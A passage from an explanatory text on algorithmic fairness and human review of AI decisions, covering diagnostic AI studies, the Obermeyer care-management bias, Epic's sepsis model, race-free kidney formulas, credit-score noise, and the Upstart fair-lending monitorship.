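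*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations tell reviewers they may override the system, train them on cases where it is known to be wrong, show them its confidence and limits when they decide, and ensure that overriding it does not harm their careers. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

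The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review works. If underwriters overrule a credit model in 2% of cases, the model may be excellent or the underwriters may have stopped reading the files. A bank can plant errors to help tell which is true. Suppose it mixes 50 fictional files with known mistakes into a month's work, and its underwriters catch 15. They are catching about 30% of errors, with a margin of roughly 13 points either way. Even with that uncertainty, the bank would learn that its underwriters miss more than half of the errors. The bank should also compare overrides by applicants' race and sex, in case its staff make exceptions mainly for people like themselves.

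### When the model is right more often

All this assumes that reviewers could improve on the system if they tried. In some tasks they may make it worse.

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and human doctors worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and deciding when to commit to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

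Suppose a hospital used a system that was right in 800 of 1,000 emergency cases, and doctors wrongly overruled it in 5% of those 800. This would add 40 errors, so to break even the doctors would have to correct 40 of the system's 200 errors, or 20%. If the system improved to 950 correct cases and doctors still overruled 5% of them, they would add about 48 errors and have to correct 95% of the system's 50 errors to break even. In general, if a system's accuracy is a, overriding it reduces errors only if reviewers are more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. That ratio is 4 for the first system and 19 for the second.

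Better systems may also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better, an effect the researchers called "falling asleep at the wheel".

Some direct evidence shows that doctors fail to get the full benefit of a system that outperforms them. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 25 doctors access to GPT-4 and 25 only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of its advantage when working alone probably came from the instructions, since the researchers wrote careful ones for it, while the doctors using it wrote their own.

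Microsoft's study compared its system with doctors but did not test doctors reviewing its answers, so it can't show how many errors doctors would add by overriding the system. In simulated cases, doctors also can't examine the patient, and every question gets a clear answer, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to talk. Each case has one accepted diagnosis, and hard cases from a journal include few people with nothing seriously wrong, so they give little idea of how often a system would raise a false alarm. The study compared the system with individual doctors, although a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. It did not measure treatment or whether patients recovered.

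These gaps limit what the study shows about hospitals, but the system's lead on diagnosis is too large to dismiss. Restrictions on the doctors clearly explained some of the lead in an earlier version of the test, when 21 generalists without references or colleagues got 19.9% of cases right, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports. References helped the doctors in the 2026 study, but the system still got more than twice as many cases right. In a separate study using records of real emergency patients, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers said the results did not mean that hospitals could remove doctors from diagnosis, Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing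 Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare its system's assessments with those of doctors working independently.

There is less reason to defer to a model in hiring and lending. Without knowing whether rejected applicants would have done the job well or repaid the loan, an employer or lender can seldom show that its software judges people better than its staff do.

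### Hearings and responsibility

Even if a model decides loans more accurately than any underwriter, a refused applicant may still want more from the bank than an accurate decision.

One benefit of human review is that applicants get a hearing. The model has only the information in the file, but an applicant who missed payments while in hospital can explain this to a person with the power to act on it. Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from hiring decisions for a similar reason, citing human flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. A hearing also matters to applicants who are refused, because someone who has made their case and received an answer has at least been treated as an individual.

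Hearings need not reduce accuracy much. An underwriter who reconsiders every decision of a model that is right 95% of the time will probably introduce more errors than they correct, because to break even they must be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. In an appeal, the applicant chooses the case and brings facts that the model lacked. If the model was wrong in half the appealed cases, the break-even ratio falls from 19 to 1, so the underwriter improves accuracy if they are at all more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one. However, the people most likely to appeal are those with the time and confidence to do so, and a bank that relied on appeals alone would leave some errors in place for everyone else.

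Human review is also meant to provide someone who answers for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful human control. The system has to respond to human reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Review by an underwriter who approves 300 refusals a day meets neither condition. The manager who chose the model and its threshold comes much closer to meeting them. Naming that manager as the responsible person would also address Green's complaint about blame.

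A right to override may still reduce accuracy, and how much loss is acceptable depends on the decision. A patient can reasonably want the final word on their own treatment even if the system is usually right. A doctor has a weaker claim to overrule a more accurate diagnosis, because the patient is the one harmed by a mistake. A hospital could let doctors override the system but require a written reason, get a second opinion when the stakes are high, and check later whether the doctor was right. After a few hundred such cases, the hospital would know which kinds of override help its patients.

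## Studies of AI systems in use in health care

Hospital records, unlike an experiment, can show which real patients a system selected, how ill they were and what their doctors did next. Obermeyer and colleagues had such records for their 2019 study of a care-management score, which is largely why the score became the standard example of a biased algorithm.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured. For each patient, they had the model's score, the insurance claims it was based on, and the following year's diagnoses, lab results and costs. They could therefore compare Black and White patients with the same score.

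Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the health system automatically listed patients for its programme of extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Counts of diagnoses can mislead, but lab results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function at equal scores. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

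The model predicted patients' health care spending from inputs that included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The model learned this spending pattern and ranked Black patients as less needy.

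### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

The model's scores were close to calibrated for cost, so it passed the check that a developer would naturally run. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

A risk score can be calibrated across racial groups for spending and still be unfair with respect to need. Suppose a health system spends $8,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $6,400 on each condition of a Black patient, and a model predicts everyone's spending perfectly. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $32,000, so they get the same score. The equation E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], where R is the score and W and B denote White and Black patients, holds when Y is spending and fails when Y is the number of conditions. A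 more accurate model of spending would reproduce the gap more exactly. An auditor therefore has to check calibration against the outcome the programme is meant to address, and the developer may never have collected data on that outcome.

Predicting cost was an understandable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

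### Replacing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
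|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The model became worse at finding expensive patients. By these figures, though, the hospital would have lost very little, because the selected patients had almost as much avoidable cost, which is the kind that such programmes mainly reduce.

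The study is better known for a larger number, its estimate that correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically listed patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's race and later health, and data on later health isn't available when a model makes its prediction, so a hospital shouldn't expect to reach 46.5% by changing the outcome its model predicts.

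Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness in each band had been picked. Doctors' review of the scores thus corrected only a small part of the bias, although eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result came from past data, and the study doesn't report how the new version performed in hospitals. It also doesn't test the programme's assumption that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from extra care. For example,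 someone with five well-managed conditions might gain less than someone with two neglected ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can destroy organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the leading US vendor of hospital record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

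Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They reported results with the alarm set at a score of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. An alarm is most likely to help patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of these patients.

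The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5. In Wong's test the AUC was 0.63, which *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes as poor. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

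One likely reason for the shortfall is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input could raise the model's score by reflecting the doctor's suspicion.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune using data from their past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 still used the original.

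Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

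The results also varied a good deal between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model has no reliable score for these patients, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

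Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the method of evaluation can matter as much as the model. They ran the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. It had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one when judged by each patient's highest score. But for patients with sepsis, that method counts only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. The locally tuned models in the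 four-system study did better on a similar test, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86.

Neither study found a marked disadvantage for any racial group, but the Boston data show a large difference by age. With one threshold for everyone, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 19 of 54 (35%) among those under 34. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so these results are a real example of the mathematical conflict over unequal base rates. A guideline that required error rates only by race would not reveal the difference by age.

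### Race in kidney estimates

Doctors usually judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is calculated from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Until 2021, the usual formulas also raised the result for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. The 2009 version multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159.

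The race adjustment could delay a Black patient's kidney transplant. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to about 20. If the formula gave 18 before the adjustment, a White patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test was adjusted to 20.9 and did not. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the threshold sooner without the race adjustment. Common estimates were also a poor match for their directly measured kidney function.

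*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports that two US kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020 and that a refitted formula without race came out in September 2021. Lesley Inker and colleagues had compared the options against directly measured kidney function. The table gives each option's median error in eGFR units.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
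|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Much of the argument was about these errors. The old formula made Black patients look healthier than they were, which could delay their care. The new one makes them look sicker and everyone else look healthier, so other patients may now get a diagnosis later. Looking sicker can also do harm, because a doctor may prescribe too low a dose of a drug or turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney. In *Eliminating Race From eGFR Calculations*, Bellini, Nozdrin and colleagues (2022) called for a fresh look at the change because of its possible effect on living donors.

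Kidney specialists had to decide how to weigh an earlier transplant for one patient against a later diagnosis for another, which a principle of equity doesn't settle. They chose a formula that spreads the error more evenly and treats the same blood test result alike. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between groups. Adding the marker costs more, but the other options only move the error from one group to another.

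The US transplant network required race-free estimates of kidney function for new registrations from July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did nothing for Black patients already on the list, and a rule in January 2023 let them recover lost waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible patients at one centre. Of these, 109 gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time, while another 104 gained none because the centre lacked the necessary old lab results. A remedy that depends on old records probably tends to miss people who had little care at the time. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the list also moves others down.

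### Which hospitals test their models

The sepsis results strongly support testing a model on each hospital's own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national studies of how many hospitals do this, based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% used predictive models, and that 61% of those users had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

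Chang and colleagues analysed the following year's survey, in which the share of users that had tested all or most of their models rose to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Hospitals that belong to larger systems account for the increase.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy, 2023 | 2024 | Tested for bias, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
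| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI at all (37% against 86% in 2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common in hospitals with high profit margins and those that had built their own models, since building and testing take similar skills. Testing was less common for tools used in billing or outpatient follow-up, possibly because hospitals consider these low-risk. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was a tool for outpatient follow-up. Other possible reasons for not testing include cost and the belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care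 Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Even with enough money and expertise, the smallest hospitals would have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year, 30 of them with sepsis, and its model catches 18 of the 30. The model's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Unless the hospital pooled its data with others, it would have to rely on the vendor's disclosures, which soon will not have to include a model card.

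These surveys rely on reports from one official at each hospital, usually the head of IT. Only about half of hospitals replied in 2024, and officials at 21% of the responding hospitals that used AI didn't know whether anyone had checked it for bias. Those who answered "yes" could have been referring to a thorough study or a brief look at a vendor's dashboard.

Hospitals are also moving towards AI tools that are harder to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but somebody has to read a note to see what it left out. The study gives no figures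 on local testing.

### Why the cause of a gap stays uncertain

The care-management model did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a paired test that changed only the patient's race. Researchers found the problem only when they compared the model's scores with the health of real patients.

Records are much weaker evidence of why a gap exists. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the choice of cost as the outcome because they had the model's inputs, outputs and objective. But they couldn't establish why Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system for historical reasons, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black, so the relationship with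 the doctor seems to matter, though nobody knows how much of the $1,801 difference in cost it explains.

Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explained in a 2020 comment in *Nature* that several causal accounts can fit the same data equally well, so researchers need experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the comment for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The choice of account affects the remedy. Predicting illness instead of cost helps whatever the cause of the bias, but if doctors also underdiagnose Black patients, a model trained on diagnoses will inherit part of the bias.

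Using a system can also change the data used to evaluate it. Researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct. An alert may also lead to early treatment that prevents the organ damage that defines sepsis, and then it looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues considered the first problem and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The Boston hospitals avoided both problems by running the model without sending alerts, but such a test can't show whether alerts help anyone.

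In a study published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors saw the model's warning and a pharmacist was notified. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. A model that ranks patients poorly can apparently still speed up treatment, although the pharmacists may account for much of the improvement.

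## Studies of credit models in use

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can follow the patients its model passes over. Most people refused a mortgage still have a credit card or a car loan, so Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used their later record on those debts, taken from credit reports, as a rough measure of how risky they were.

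### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million US consumers to property records and marketing data. They checked how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious default on other debts in the two years after someone applied for a mortgage. The score's AUC, a measure of how accurately it ranks people by risk, was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and about 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

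The gap in accuracy between groups may arise because developers fit a single model mostly to White borrowers' data, which they could correct by refitting the model. It may also arise because some groups' credit reports contain less useful information. Blattner and Nelson tested these explanations by training their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each report. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or when they gave the groups equal weight.

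Differences in the contents of credit files accounted for roughly half of the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans didn't narrow the gap.

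A noisy score hurts good applicants because a lender has to rely less on their own record and more on the average for applicants like them. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is 10% or more, the average applicant's risk is 14%, and one applicant's score indicates a risk of 4%. If the score is precise enough to be given three-quarters of the weight, the bank's estimate is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 14 = 6.5%, and it approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. That would cut the weight to about 38% and raise the estimate to about 10.2%, so the bank would refuse an applicant with the same score.

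Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market suggests that if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, minority applicants' approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving creditworthy people whom lenders now refuse. Low-income applicants' approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also show that some applicants are bad risks. These estimates assume perfect competition between lenders.

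A fairness constraint alone can't produce the same gain. A bank could loosen its cut-off for minority applicants until approval rates matched, but it still couldn't tell which of the extra borrowers would repay. For that it needs more information about them, which Reich calls "affirmative information". The lack of information also tends to perpetuate itself, because people who can't borrow have fewer chances to build a credit file.

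Extra data doesn't always improve lending decisions. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, let some applicants with little credit history submit their record of buying Apple devices. It ended the scheme after finding that the data didn't make its decisions more accurate, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

### Who gains from a more flexible model

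A lender can switch to a more powerful model without changing its data. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) examined who would benefit from such a switch, using nearly ten million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning, and compared the two estimates for each borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch.

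The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders used these predictions. They explained in a VoxEU column that machine learning widened the gaps in interest rates between groups but helped disadvantaged groups get approved. An auditor who checked only approval rates would report an improvement and miss the wider gaps in interest rates.

Slides by Fuster and colleagues use two groups and a curved relationship to illustrate how a model can have this effect without using race. The following figures are invented. An older model can fit only a straight line to the relationship between debt and risk, while the newer one can fit the true curve.

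| Applicant's debt | Risk, older model | Risk, newer model | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 4% | 80 | 120 |
| Medium | 8% | 6% | 140 | 60 |
| High | 13% | 14% | 80 | 120 |

Under the older model, both groups have an average risk of 8%. Under the newer one, the average is 7.6% for group A and 8.4% for group B, because more of group B's members are at the extremes. A flexible model could also predict a borrower's race from combinations of other details, but Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change in interest rates to the better fit, so removing proxies for race would leave most of that change.

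The newer estimates are more accurate but widen the gap between groups, so whether the change is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The study simulated lenders' behaviour, and real lenders changing models might have adjusted their prices differently.

### Prices set by people and by algorithms

The interest rates that lenders actually charge are hard to compare because a higher rate may reflect a higher risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, dealt with this by studying mortgages for which the lender passes on most of the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many US mortgages for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If a lender pays the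 same to guarantee two borrowers' loans, it is hard to attribute a difference in their interest rates to risk.

Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with a large minority population. They put the total cost at over $450 million a year. In their 2019 working paper, the gap on loans to buy a home was 0.079 percentage points, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan, a difference few borrowers would notice.

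Online fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms and rarely meet applicants, didn't eliminate the gap. Their disparities were similar to those of other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The working paper (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) reported results more favourable to algorithms, with less price discrimination by fintech lenders in general and none in their approvals, so people who cite it should check the later version.

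An algorithm could produce such gaps by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around, which may be profitable but has nothing to do with whether they will repay. The gaps could also have a more innocent explanation. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued from FHA data that some groups more often pay an upfront fee in return for a lower rate, which would make a comparison of rates alone misleading. Popick (2022) accounted for both rates and fees and still found disparities. A lender testing its own prices should include both.

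### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that finds an approval gap can look for a similarly accurate model with a smaller gap. It can often find one because many models predict default about equally well but rank applicants differently. The lender trains many models, for example by leaving out different inputs or changing the training settings. It then plots each model's accuracy against its approval gap, discards any model that another beats on both, and chooses among the rest.

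Suppose a bank tests three models on the records of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants and sets each model's cut-off so that it approves 1,200 people. The bank gains $2,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one. (For simplicity, the example assumes that the bank knows how every loan would turn out.)

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Defaults | Profit |
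|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 480 | 0.67 | 60 | $1,740,000 |
| B | 670 | 530 | 0.79 | 63 | $1,707,000 |
| C | 630 | 570 | 0.90 | 78 | $1,542,000 |

Moving from A to B costs the bank 1.9% of its profit and gives loans to 50 more Black applicants. Moving from B to C gives loans to another 40 but costs five times as much. Most people would probably consider B a reasonable replacement for A, but the choice between B and C is harder. A bank that insisted on the highest profit would keep A, and one that insisted on an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would need C.

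No guideline specifies how much accuracy the bank must give up. Singapore's FEAT principles call for a justification but don't define one. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether a lender's business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that neither US agencies nor courts had set a numerical threshold. Some lenders set their own, such as a maximum 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy. A 2026 US rule has since cut back disparate-impact claims in lending, which gives lenders less legal reason to look for less discriminatory models.

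In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models, some with more than 1,000 inputs, produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Its examiners used freely available software to build alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well.

### The disagreement over Upstart

The most detailed public record of such a search concerns Upstart, a US company whose AI model helps banks and investors make personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the model's use of information about applicants' education could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. (The student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts in 2025 over similar concerns.) Upstart disputed the findings but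 reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as others. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was below 90% of White applicants' rate, the monitor's threshold for starting a search.

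Upstart measured accuracy with an error score, where lower is better. Two of the alternative models the monitor found illustrate the stakes.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
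| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's own predictions are exactly right, which puts any other model at a disadvantage. Upstart would earn more in fees under either alternative because it would arrange more loans, but its investors would bear the expected loss.

The monitor judged that Model 2 was good enough but Model 4 was not. It reasoned that Upstart can't know exactly how accurate its model will be on new loans. The average error score was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative whose score falls within the same range should also meet its needs. Upstart replied that the right test is to compare the alternative with its own model on the same loans.

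The two tests can produce opposite results. Suppose Upstart's model has error scores of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five batches of loans, and an alternative scores five points worse on each. The first model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is well within the monitor's range. But the alternative did worse on every batch, so a direct comparison shows it is less accurate.

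Upstart has the better statistical argument about which model predicts more accurately. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a company does. Using 15 batches instead of five would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5, but a given loss of accuracy would still cost investors the same amount.

The monitor has the better argument about whether a small loss matters. When it tested a similar alternative on loans from a later period, a disadvantage of 8.9 points fell to 0.4. The test was flawed because some later data had influenced the choice of inputs, but it suggests that small differences may not last. Upstart didn't usually replace a model for an improvement of less than one point, so it has little basis for treating a loss that small as decisive.

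Upstart changed its model before the monitor had finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. The company accepted most of the other recommendations but rejected the monitor's accuracy standard, and the two sides reached an impasse, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The monitor warned that a lender that accepts no measured loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its tests. Upstart says on its website that it offered its own method of finding alternatives, but that the monitor did not validate the method's benefits. The company had earlier described the gap as an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, National Mortgage News reported.

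A lender could avoid much of this dispute by deciding before the search how large a loss it will accept, in money or extra defaults. One sensible limit is the drop in accuracy it already tolerates before rebuilding a model. Outsiders could still object that the limit is too strict, but the lender could not change it after seeing which model it would have to adopt.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

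A lender needs to know its applicants' race to run any of these tests. US lenders must collect this information for mortgages, but they generally may not ask for it for most other loans. The ban protects applicants' privacy and keeps lenders from using their answers against them, but it also makes discrimination harder to find.

Testers usually estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname in census data, then adjusts this for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, ignoring other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

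(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 67%

If the neighbourhood figures were the other way round, the probability would be 18%. Many testers then assign each person to the most likely group, as Blattner and Nelson did, so they would count a Black applicant with this surname in a mostly White area as White.

Mistakes in labelling applicants' race can hide a gap in approval rates. A lender might approve 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. If 30% of the people labelled Black are really White, and 5% of those labelled White are really Black, the measured rates become 59% and 46%. The ratio rises to 0.78, and slightly less accurate labels would raise it above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

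That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to approval, which is often wrong. Black people in mostly White areas may have higher incomes and get approved more often. If the method labels them White, the approval rate for Black applicants looks lower than it is, and the measured gap is too large. Jiahao Chen and colleagues found this kind of overestimate in 2019 when they compared estimated race with the race that mortgage applicants had reported.

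The method also fails completely for some groups. Relman Colfax didn't test Upstart's model for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable, so nobody knows whether the model treats them worse. Testers can reduce errors for larger groups by using the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single label, but this doesn't remove the bias in every case.

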